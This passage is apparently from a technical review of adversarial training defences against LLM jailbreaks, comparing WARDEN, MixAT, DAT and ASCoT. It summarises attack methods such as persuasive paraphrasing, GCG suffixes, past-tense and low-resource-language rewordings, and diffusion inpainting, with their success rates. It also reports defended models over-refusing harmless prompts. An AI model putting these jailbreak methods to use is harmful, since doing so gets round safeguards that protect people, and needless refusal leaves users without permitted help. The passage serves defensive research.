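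It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the penalty, because Fu and Wang gave the adversarial losses a weight of 0.5 in CAT and only 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight could by itself produce the pattern on Vicuna and Mistral, where the model is more useful but easier to attack. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1.0 had little effect on robustness or usefulness, but Fu and Wang report no run with the lower weight and no penalty.

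Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91.0% before training to 15.8% with CAT and was still only 29.1% with ER-CAT.

WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leaves the perturbations alone and changes how training combines the losses of different examples. Existing methods take a plain average, which can hide a few requests on which the model is still very vulnerable. WARDEN minimises the worst average loss over all reweightings of the examples that stay within a set distance of equal weights. This amounts to giving each example a weight proportional to

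$$\exp\!\left(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is its adversarial loss, $\kappa$ is a small constant for numerical stability and $\lambda$ controls how sharply training concentrates on the hard cases. Take two examples with losses of 1 and 3. If $\lambda+\kappa$ is 10, the harder one gets 55% of the weight, and if it is 1, the harder one gets 88%. One version of WARDEN learns $\lambda$ along with the model's weights, and another recalculates the best value at every step.

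Zhang and colleagues added WARDEN to several existing methods and tested the models on 40 harmful requests, sent on their own and with three kinds of jailbreak. Attack success fell most for the methods that had started with the highest rates. On Mistral-7B, adding WARDEN cut the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO and from 10.0% to 5.6% for CAT, while usefulness stayed about the same.

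On other models, part of the gain came with over-refusal. CAPO with WARDEN cut the attack success rate on Zephyr-7B from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama3-8B, one version with WARDEN stopped every attack in the test but answered only 65% of the harmless requests, while the model without WARDEN answered all of them.

Some of the smaller gains may also be within the normal variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues tested the CAT version of Llama3-8B released by its developers and another that Zhang's team retrained with the public code. GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests with the released model and 22.5% with the retrained one. The second version of WARDEN, at 17.5%, did better than the retrained model but much worse than the released one. Reweighting also applies only to the attacks generated during training,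 and Zhang and colleagues say it does not guarantee robustness to very different ones.

Chen and colleagues tried to generate a wider range of attacks during training. They argue that latent training usually aims at one fixed harmful answer, so it teaches the model to resist only simple compliance. Real jailbreaks can also lead the model to answer in a role, in another language or in program code. Their target-free method specifies no harmful answer. It learns a set of directions to add to the hidden states at an early layer, and measures the average change each one causes at a deeper layer across many harmful prompts.

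The inner step then maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix $C$ whose columns are these changes, which is the sum of its singular values:

$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_K} \lVert C \rVert_* \qquad \text{with } \lVert v_k \rVert_2 = 1$$

The norm is large when the changes are strong and point in different directions. Two changes of length 1 give a norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. Each column is an average over prompts, so a direction must also produce similar changes across prompts, or the changes cancel out. The outer step trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all these directions while keeping its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

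Chen and colleagues tested three models against seven attacks using the StrongREJECT score, which measures how much useful harmful content the answers contain. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B and includes, for comparison, the earlier latent method that aims at a fixed answer. CodeChameleon disguises requests as programming tasks. The last row shows the share of harmless borderline prompts that the model refused.

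| Test on Qwen2.5-7B | No extra training | Latent training with a fixed target | Target-free training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.9 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| TAP | 34.3 | 17.7 | 11.6 |
| CodeChameleon | 23.3 | 19.9 | 6.3 |
| Over-refusal | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |

The CodeChameleon result is the best evidence that variety helps, because the older latent methods barely affected this attack on any of the three models. An ablation, which changed one part of the method at a time, also supports this. Training with the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training with all 512, and both protected much better than training with a single direction aimed at a fixed answer.

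The over-refusal figures warrant more caution because the training data included 1,000 harmless borderline prompts from the same collection as the test, although no prompt appeared in both sets. Even with this training, refusals of such prompts roughly doubled on Qwen and Llama-3-8B and more than tripled on Mistral-7B, where they had been rare.

After training, TAP, the rewriting attack, was still the most effective of the seven attacks on Qwen and Mistral, with scores above 11. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding a vector to the hidden states reaches only representations near those the model already has, and a thorough rewording may produce representations far from them.

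## MixAT: training on rewritten requests and perturbed embeddings together

*MIXAT* introduces MixAT, a method that deals with thorough rewordings of harmful requests by first rewriting the request and then perturbing the embeddings of the rewritten version. This requires semantic attacks to train on, which researchers had already found several ways to produce.

### Producing semantic attacks for training

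Developers usually have other language models write the semantic attacks. The main difficulty is keeping them varied, because a model that writes many jailbreaks tends to repeat the few ideas that work.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles to keep its attack prompts varied. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. At every step, a language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to fit another. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The cell then stores whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B.

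Samvelyan and colleagues then fine-tuned that model on 1,200 such prompts paired with refusals. The attack success rate on 300 held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. But the held-out prompts came from other runs of the same search against the same original model, so they closely resembled the training prompts. When Samvelyan and colleagues repeated the search against the fine-tuned model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. R2D2 showed a similar gap between old and freshly computed suffixes, so the problem is not limited to gibberish suffixes.

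*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected almost 17,000 jailbreak prompts from two public logs of real users' chatbot conversations and used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in each one. Merging duplicates left 5,688 distinct tactics. A language model then rewrote plain harmful requests using random combinations of these tactics, and filters discarded rewrites that had drifted off topic or become harmless. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 examples, including about 83,000 rewritten harmful requests and nearly as many harmless requests rewritten with the same tactics.

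The harmless rewrites were essential. The table below shows results for Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on general instructions plus different parts of the dataset. The new jailbreaks in the second column come from the same rewriting process as the training data, while the older ones in the last column were written by people.

| Safety data added | New jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless rewrites refused | Older human-written jailbreaks that succeed |
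|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 66.0% |
| Plain requests only, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 1.2% | 43.7% |
| Harmful requests only, plain and rewritten | 0.2% | 54.4% | 36.7% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 1.6% | 14.0% |

Without harmless examples, the model learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. The last column is the better test of generalisation. After training on the full dataset, the attack success rate there was 14.0%, about eight times the rate on the new jailbreaks.

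MixAT gets its rewritten requests from a method that needs less computation. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compiled 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as logical appeal and expert endorsement, and sorted them into 13 strategies. A paraphrasing model receives a plain request and the name of a technique, and uses the technique to rewrite the request as a persuasive adversarial prompt (PAP). PAP does not optimise tokens, and its basic form needs no feedback from the target model. The prompt shows few signs of an attack, since it is fluent and has no suffix to cut off. With up to ten tries per request, Zeng and colleagues broke Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on more than 92% of requests.

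MixAT uses PAP because it is strong and varied, and because the paraphrases for a training run cost less than a dollar. But PAP covers fewer tactics than users come up with. WildTeaming counted 118 distinct tactics in 398 PAP prompts and 510 in 666 human-written jailbreaks.

### How MixAT combines the two kinds of attack

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) looks for the worst small shift $\delta$ around the embeddings $E(x)$ of a plain request $x$. MixAT looks around the request's rewordings $R(x)$ as well:

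$$\{\,E(x') + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

It can't search all of $R(x)$, so it samples. For each batch of harmful requests, training goes as follows:

1. With probability $\alpha$, replace the requests with paraphrases that use randomly chosen persuasion techniques. Otherwise leave them as they are.
2. Take ten gradient steps to find the shift, within the radius $\epsilon$, that makes the harmful answer most likely.
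3. Update the weights with the same kinds of loss as R2D2 and CAT, using one fixed sentence as the refusal.

The mixing parameter $\alpha$ is 0.5 by default, so about half the batches contain paraphrases. At $\alpha = 0$, MixAT is simply CAT.

The paper also tests a variant, DualAT, which uses both kinds of attack but never on the same example. Each batch contains either paraphrases without a perturbation or plain requests with one:

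$$R(x) \,\cup\, \{\,E(x)+\delta \;:\; \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

Here the first set stands for the paraphrases' unshifted embeddings. DualAT therefore trains on a small ball around the original request and on the paraphrases as isolated points, while MixAT trains on a ball around every paraphrase it samples. At $\alpha = 1$, DualAT trains only on paraphrases, a method the paper calls PAP-AT.

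The balls are too small to contain much real text other than the paraphrase at the centre. So if MixAT does better than DualAT, it is probably because a perturbed paraphrase is a harder example that teaches the model something more general, rather than because training covers more of the prompts people could type. *MIXAT* offers some support for this by comparing six prompts, among which the perturbed paraphrase was the least similar to the original request and was closer to the GCG prompts, but so few prompts can only illustrate the idea.

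In *A Hierarchical Two-Stage Adversarial Training Framework for Defending LLMs Against Jailbreak Attacks*, a master's project at San José State University, Reddy Shada (2025) instead trains models first against token-level attacks and then against semantic ones, and reports lower attack success on every model.

### Results on Zephyr-7B

The central experiment uses Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. MixAT's developers attacked their own models and the released R2D2 and CAT models with the same methods. The table gives the attack success rate for plain harmful requests and for four of the six attacks. The last column covers jailbreak templates that people wrote and shared online.

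| Training | Plain requests | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% |
| R2D2 (suffixes) | 7.5% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 45.0% |
| CAT (perturbed embeddings) | 2.5% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| PAP-AT (paraphrases only) | 17.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
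| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5.0% |

R2D2 and PAP-AT have opposite weaknesses. R2D2, which was trained on suffixes, stopped GCG completely but gave harmful answers to 65% of paraphrased requests. PAP-AT, which was trained on paraphrases, stopped nearly all of those requests, but GCG succeeded against it 55% of the time. CAT falls between them on both attacks. Testing with only one of these attacks would have made either R2D2 or PAP-AT look almost perfectly robust.

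MixAT improves on CAT only against semantic attacks. GCG's success rate against MixAT is 12.5%, compared with 5% against the released CAT model and 12.5% against a CAT model that MixAT's developers trained. They reduced MixAT's rate to 2.5% by making a tenth of the training examples GCG prompts, but this lengthened training from about 2 hours to 16 on an H200 GPU. Standard MixAT took 8 GPU-hours on A100s, compared with about 13 for CAT and 128 for R2D2, partly because it goes through the data twice while CAT goes through it five times.

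### The "at least one attack" rate

An attacker can try several methods on the same request. *MIXAT* therefore also reports an "at least one attack" success rate, the share of requests on which any tested attack succeeded. In the invented example below, a tester tries three attacks on five requests.

| Request | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Yes |
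| 2 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Yes |
| 3 | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Yes |
| 4 | Fails | Fails | Fails | No |
| 5 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Yes |
| Success rate | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

Each attack works on at most two of the five requests, but together the three break four. The combined rate can never be lower than the best single attack's rate, and it is higher whenever another attack succeeds on a request that the best one could not break. It equals the sum of the single rates only if no two attacks succeed on the same request. Wei and colleagues used the term "adaptive" for an attacker who succeeds on a request if any of the attacks works. Adding attacks can raise the combined rate but never lower it, so the figures are comparable only between models tested against the same set of attacks.

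On Zephyr-7B, the rate was 77.5% for both R2D2 and PAP-AT, though for opposite reasons. It was 70% for CAT, 22.5% for DualAT and 15% for MixAT. Against MixAT, GCG succeeded on five requests and human-written jailbreaks succeeded on two. One request was vulnerable to both, so together they succeeded on six.

MixAT's developers repeated the comparison on five other models. R2D2 drops out because they used only the released Zephyr version.

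| Model | No extra training | CAT | PAP-AT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 70.0% | 77.5% | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 90.0% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 100% | 82.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

MixAT had the lowest rate on every model, including the two larger Qwen models, while the order of CAT and PAP-AT varied by model. Because the developers made most of their design choices on Zephyr-7B, the Qwen results are good evidence that they did not merely tune the method to one model. MixAT's rate was high only on Mistral-7B. Although Mistral-7B comes from the same base model as Zephyr, at least one attack succeeded on more than half of the requests, and GCG alone succeeded on 40%.

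### Which part of the training matters

At $\alpha = 1$, MixAT differs from PAP-AT only in adding perturbations to the paraphrases it trains on. On Zephyr-7B, the perturbations cut GCG's success rate from 55% to 2.5% and that of human-written jailbreaks from 57.5% to 10%. The "at least one" rate fell from 77.5% to 12.5%. Although the perturbations lie close to semantic attacks, they also protected the model against gibberish suffixes.

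The paraphrases matter just as much. Using them in only a tenth of the batches reduced the "at least one" rate from 75% to 22.5%. Between $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the rate varied between 5% and 22.5% with no clear trend, so the exact proportion doesn't seem to matter much.

MixAT had a lower rate than DualAT at eight of the nine values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.9, often by a wide margin. This is better evidence for perturbing the paraphrases themselves than the result at the default setting, which would be weak evidence alone because the two methods differ by only three requests.

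Training also has to update the attacks as the model changes. In another experiment, MixAT's developers computed all the training attacks against the original model and left them unchanged. This raised the "at least one" rate from 15% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 55% on Llama3-8B. Because a separate model writes the paraphrases, the perturbations probably account for most of the difference. This fits the experience with image classifiers.

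### The cost in refused harmless requests

*MIXAT* measures over-refusal with two sets of harmless prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote the easier set, 40 simple questions phrased like HarmBench's harmful requests. The harder set is XSTest, with 250 prompts. The table gives the share of each set that each version of Zephyr-7B answered.

| Training | Easier set answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|
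| No extra training | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 30.0% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 97.5% | 50.8% |
| PAP-AT | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 85.0% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 97.5% | 74.0% |

R2D2's robustness looks much less impressive here because it refused 28 of the 40 simple questions. MixAT refused only one of them, but it refused about a quarter of the XSTest prompts, where the original model had refused almost none.

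The 74% figure varies with the random seed. Three training runs that differed only in their seed answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of XSTest, although all three had the same "at least one" rate of 12.5% (without the human-written jailbreaks). A developer who checked only the attacks would miss that one of these models refuses about three times as many harmless prompts as another.

Larger models fared worse. After MixAT, Qwen2.5-14B answered 40.4% of XSTest and Qwen2.5-32B 47.2%, compared with about 99% for both before training. Llama3-8B answered 40.0%, and its score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, fell from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100. Zephyr lost only about 7 points. *MIXAT* concludes that its method offers the best compromise between robustness and usefulness, but that is debatable for Llama3-8B. A released model trained with latent adversarial training had a higher "at least one" rate,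 40% against MixAT's 25%, but answered 63.6% of XSTest and all 40 of the easier questions. MixAT's developers could not reproduce that model's robustness with the public code, so the robustness may have come from a lucky training run.

Perturbing plain requests may cause the refusals. On Zephyr, MixAT answered 93.6% of XSTest when every batch contained paraphrases and only 45.6% when none did. XSTest prompts are short and direct, so a model that learns to refuse short, direct requests under perturbation could easily start refusing harmless ones too. However, the results in between are erratic, with 86.4% at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 53.6% at $\alpha = 0.9$, and a single run at each setting can't separate the effect of $\alpha$ from that of the seed. MixAT's harmless training data is also all ordinary conversation, whereas WildJailbreak guards against over-refusal by including harmless requests written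 in the style of the attacks.

MixAT stores its changes to the model in LoRA matrices. After training, developers can multiply one of these matrices by a number below 1, which weakens the defence and restores some usefulness. On Zephyr, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness.

### How much the tests can establish

Every attack success rate in the Zephyr table is a multiple of 2.5%, or one in 40. *MIXAT* confirms that the test used 40 requests, the first in HarmBench's test set that do not ask for copyrighted text. If an attack really succeeds on a share $p$ of such requests, the chance of seeing no success in 40 is $(1-p)^{40}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

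$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.072$$

The true rate could therefore be about 7% where the table shows 0%. This estimate assumes the 40 requests were chosen at random, but they were the first 40 in a list.

A larger test supports the calculation. MixAT's developers tested 240 requests, both unmodified and with the PAP, PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN attacks. None of these had broken the MixAT model on the original 40 requests, but at least one succeeded on 6.7% of the 240, compared with 56.2% for CAT. MixAT's advantage is therefore real, although the attacks' success rate against it is not zero. The larger test left out GCG, the attack that worked best against MixAT on Zephyr, because running it would have taken six days per model on an A100.

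The comparison with CAT is also less precise than it appears in the tables, because the attacks involve chance. Three runs of PAIR against the same CAT model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests, and the "at least one" rate was 70%, 40% and 55%. The Zephyr table uses the run least favourable to CAT. MixAT's "at least one" rate varied only between 12.5% and 17.5%, so MixAT was still much more robust than CAT.

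PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on only 7.5% of the HarmBench requests, but on 87.5% of 40 harmful requests from XSTest. The XSTest requests are mostly questions, whereas HarmBench's are mostly commands, so this may be the weakness with polite questions that Xhonneux and colleagues had noticed. PAP, TAP and PAIR had no successes against MixAT on either set.

The results also depend on numerical precision. In the main experiments, the models were trained and tested with their weights rounded to 4 bits, which saves memory. Without this rounding, PAP's success rate with MixAT was 10% instead of 0%, and the "at least one" rate on Zephyr was 22.5%.

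The larger uncertainty is about the choice of attacks. All of them were already public, and the PAP test uses the same list of persuasion techniques as the training. Most of the attacks searched for prompts against the MixAT model itself, which makes the test harder than one with a fixed list of prompts, but nobody altered an attack to exploit how MixAT works.

Results with I-FSJ suggest that the ranking could change with other kinds of attack. I-FSJ fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, rather than rewriting the request or relying only on a gibberish suffix. On Llama3-8B it succeeded on 94% of requests before any extra training, on none with CAT and on 8% with MixAT. *MIXAT* acknowledges that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt and devise strategies that the training did not cover.

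## Two attempts to train against unseen attacks

A model can withstand a long automated search for jailbreaks and still give a harmful answer when someone translates the same request or puts it in the past tense. MixAT added one family of rewordings to the training attacks, but no developer can list every rewording in advance. Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to prepare models for attacks that nobody has collected. One uses a generative model to sample natural prompts that lead to harmful answers, and the other trains on new combinations of known tactics.

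### Past tense and translation

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each one into a question about the past. They allowed 20 rewordings per request and counted the attack as successful if any rewording drew a harmful answer. They repeated the experiment with questions about the future. The table gives some of their success rates, as judged by GPT-4.

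| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The extra tries explain only part of the increase, because just one past-tense rewording per request already succeeded on 57% of the requests with GPT-4o. Tense may not be the main cause for R2D2, since the future tense worked almost as well as the past. R2D2's known weakness with polite questions may explain both results.

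A developer who knows about the past-tense gap can close it easily. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations mixed with refusals of 50 requests rewritten in the past tense, then tested it on past-tense versions of the other 50. The attack success rate fell from 74% to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the training data, and to zero when they made up 5%. Refusals of harmless borderline requests rose from 3% to 6% and 22%, respectively. Training on past-tense requests thus carried over to new past-tense requests, whereas the original training on direct requests had not carried over to the past tense.

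Translation exposed a similar gap. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests with Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4 in 12 languages. Fewer than 1% succeeded in English, compared with 53% in Zulu. 79% succeeded in at least one of four low-resource languages, for which little training text exists, compared with 11% for four high-resource languages. Yong and colleagues saw this as mismatched generalisation, since GPT-4 could answer requests in Zulu but its safety training had not carried over to the language. They did not test a model with R2D2's kind of adversarial training.

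Newer models still show both weaknesses, though not consistently. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on 60 requests about crimes in West Africa, in English and Hausa. The models answered safely 40.0% of the time in the present tense, 15.6% in the past and 57.2% in the future. Switching to Hausa lowered GPT-5.1's share of safe answers from 45.4% to 30.8% but raised Claude's from 37.1% to 44.6%. Some of the requests were about things like cheating in exams, which may explain why even the direct versions often drew unsafe answers. A question about how people cheated five years ago is also less clearly harmful than a request for help with cheating now.

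*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, finds that safety still weakens as a language's resources decrease. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible reason, though its evidence is correlational: prompts in these languages are only weakly connected to the internal representations that English safety training produces. Other old gaps have nearly closed. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), campaigns of 50,000 attempts to disguise requests succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, although attacks that adapted to the models' answers did better.

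### Poor coverage and weak search

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain the failures on reworded requests by separating two errors in adversarial training. Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss averaged over all the prompts that naturally lead to harmful answers:

$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat{y}) \sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta,\, \hat{y};\, \theta)\Big]$$

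Here $q$ is the distribution of prompts $x$ and harmful answers $\hat{y}$ in real language, and $\delta$ is a shift of the prompt's embeddings. Developers do not have $q$, so they average over the $n$ examples in their training set:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta} L(x_i+\delta,\, \hat{y}_i;\, \theta)$$

Optimisation error arises when the search for $\delta$ misses the worst shift, and approximation error arises when the $n$ prompts represent $q$ badly. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods improved the search but neglected how well the prompts represent $q$. A stronger search around a command does not help with a past-tense question that lies outside the region searched.

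Hu and colleagues also distinguish between data-specific and model-specific prompts. A data-specific prompt tends to draw a harmful answer from many models, because those models learned from much of the same text. A model-specific prompt, such as a typical GCG suffix, exploits the quirks of one model and transfers poorly to others. Hu and colleagues want more data-specific prompts in training.

### Sampling prompts for a given answer

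An ordinary language model generates text from left to right, so it can predict an answer from a prompt but has no direct way to find prompts that fit a given answer. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, using the context on both sides. It can therefore take a fixed answer and fill in the missing prompt, a procedure called inpainting.

Hu and colleagues use this in distributional adversarial training (DAT), which goes as follows:

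1. Take a harmful behaviour from HarmBench's training set, together with an answer that agrees to the request.
2. Have LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, write 1,000 prompts that fit the answer.
3. Send the prompts to the target model, score its replies with StrongREJECT, and keep the 16 prompts that work best.
4. Run continuous adversarial training on the prompts from all the behaviours, 1,600 in total, while penalising changes in the model's answers to ordinary prompts.

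The inner search is also less constrained than in the original version of continuous training, because Hu and colleagues set the radius so large that only the number of search steps limits the shift. They made the same change to the continuous training (CAT) model they used for comparison.

### The bound and its fidelity assumption

Hu and colleagues also prove a theorem about using the diffusion model's prompts in place of real ones. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the same average as $R_{\text{pop}}$, but with prompts from the diffusion model. If the worst-case loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

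$$\big|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big| \;\le\; 2M\varepsilon \qquad \text{provided that} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot \mid \hat{y}),\, p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot \mid \hat{y})\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The condition on the right is the fidelity assumption, which requires the diffusion model's prompts for a harmful answer to be distributed much like real ones.

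The proof first bounds the difference for each harmful answer. Because the loss lies between $-M$ and $M$, replacing the real distribution of prompts with the diffusion model's changes the average loss by at most $2M$ times the distance between the distributions. Averaging over answers gives the bound on the risks. With $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the two risks differ by at most 0.2. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound is 5, which is of little use for a loss that only ranges from $-5$ to 5.

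Nobody knows how large $\varepsilon$ is. Calculating it would require knowing the probability, in real language, of every possible prompt for a given harmful answer. A large sample of real prompts would not be enough, because two collections of long prompts rarely have a prompt in common, whether or not they come from the same distribution. A diffusion model could also generate convincing prompts while leaving out whole types of rewording, and DAT is supposed to prevent such omissions.

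Even a small $\varepsilon$ would not guarantee much about DAT, because the theorem assumes training on unfiltered prompts from the diffusion model, while DAT keeps only the 1.6% that work best. The distribution of selected prompts has a total variation distance of 0.984 from the diffusion model's distribution, so it would not match real language even if the diffusion model matched it perfectly. Selection may be sensible, since prompts that work probably teach the model more, but the theorem does not justify it. Hu and colleagues also removed the loss cut-offs that Xhonneux and colleagues had used, so the training does not guarantee a finite $M$.

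$R_{\text{pop}}$ also doesn't match the threat from attackers, because it weights prompts by how often they occur in real language. A very rare prompt hardly affects it, even though a single one that works is enough for an attacker.

### Results against earlier defences

Hu and colleagues tested the defences on 100 JailbreakBench requests. Best-of-N makes 1,000 random changes to the spelling and capitals of each request, and the inpainting attack uses prompts written by a diffusion model. The table gives attack success rates for Llama3-8B, and its last column gives the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered. The Circuit Breakers defence disrupts the internal states behind harmful answers. This version of MixAT includes GCG prompts in its training.

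| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
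| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT has by far the lowest "at least one" rate. The result is even clearer on Qwen2.5-14B, where the rate is 18% for DAT, 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT. But on that model DAT's inner search took 40 steps and CAT's took 20, so part of the difference may come from a stronger search.

DAT's whole advantage over MixAT depends on the inpainting attack. On Llama3-8B, the other attacks each succeed at most 8% of the time against DAT and at most 4% against MixAT. DAT also uses inpainting to get its training prompts, so the attack is not new to the model, although the test requests may be, since they come from a different benchmark. Samvelyan and colleagues' held-out test had the same limitation.

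The other defences' failures still matter because an attacker could exploit them without access to the target model. Inpainting prompts made for an undefended Llama3-8B worked on other models, including two defended ones, much more often than GCG prompts did. Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT failed because it trains on model-specific attacks such as GCG. That cannot be the full explanation, because MixAT also trains on persuasive paraphrases, which are not tailored to any one model.

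The table shows that DAT needs both its parts. Training on diffusion prompts without perturbations stopped most inpainting attacks but left the model open to Best-of-N. CAT alone did the reverse.

Two further experiments varied the training prompts. Raising the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the inpainting success rate from 54% to 22%, at settings that differ from those in the table. When training used the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective, the rate was 61%. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the prompts must be data-specific. But the least effective prompts had failed against the undefended model, so the experiment mainly compares training on successful attacks with training on failed ones.

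Hu and colleagues present past-tense and translated requests as the failures that motivate DAT, but their experiments include neither. DAT may not fix these failures. Its diffusion model starts from an answer that agrees to carry out a request, which fits a direct request better than a question about history. An English answer also makes a Zulu prompt unlikely. These rewordings may therefore be rare among the 1,000 samples, and selecting 16 could remove the few that occur.

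DAT's effect on harmless prompts is similar to that of the other adversarial training methods. Circuit Breakers looks better, but its training data included XSTest. All these XSTest scores are lower than those in *MIXAT*, even for models without extra training, so they should be compared only with one another.

StrongREJECT both selected the training prompts and scored the test answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that automated judges can come close to random guessing when the attack or the target model changes. A difference of a few points in the table therefore means little, but the gap between 36% and 77% is harder to attribute to grading error.

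### New jailbreaks as combinations of old tactics

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) start from published attacks. They propose that new jailbreaks mostly recombine tactics, which they call skills, from earlier attacks. For example, the persuasive paraphrases in MixAT's training data and the automated attack AutoDAN-Turbo both present harmful requests as academic work.

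To examine this, Dabas and colleagues collected 32 attack papers from November 2022 to November 2024. They used language models to compare jailbreak prompts with the original requests and describe each skill used in the rewriting, which produced 16,901 descriptions. Because many were near-duplicates, they compressed the skills from before 15 August 2024 into a "jailbreak dictionary" of about 397 primitives, each with a name, a definition and an example. They report a compression of about 35 to 1, which implies that roughly 14,000 of the descriptions came from before that date.

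*Adversarial Déjà Vu* then tested the dictionary on the later attacks. The method tries to express each skill in those attacks as a weighted combination of a few primitives from the dictionary, and a score measures how well the combination explains the skill. On average, each skill needed about five to seven primitives. The scores rose as the dictionary covered more of the earlier attacks, then levelled off. Dabas and colleagues interpret this as a sign that attacks now contain less and less that is new.

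Their defence, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), is based on the hypothesis that attackers mostly recombine old skills. It rewrites harmful requests to use several primitives at once and trains the model to refuse many such combinations. One example combines a request for program code with a story that appeals to authority. If the hypothesis is right, the model should also refuse combinations it was not trained on.

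Dabas and colleagues report that ASCoT made Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B more robust to the later attacks, including multi-turn ones, while keeping over-refusal low. The Llama model did better than OpenAI's o4-mini on most attack families, with a similar over-refusal rate. Covering more skills improved robustness in a way that adding data alone did not, and combining more skills in one prompt helped against more complex attacks. These findings are good evidence that varied training data helps, as *WildTeaming at Scale* also found, whether or not the hypothesis about new attacks is true.

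### Simulated jailbreaks inside the model

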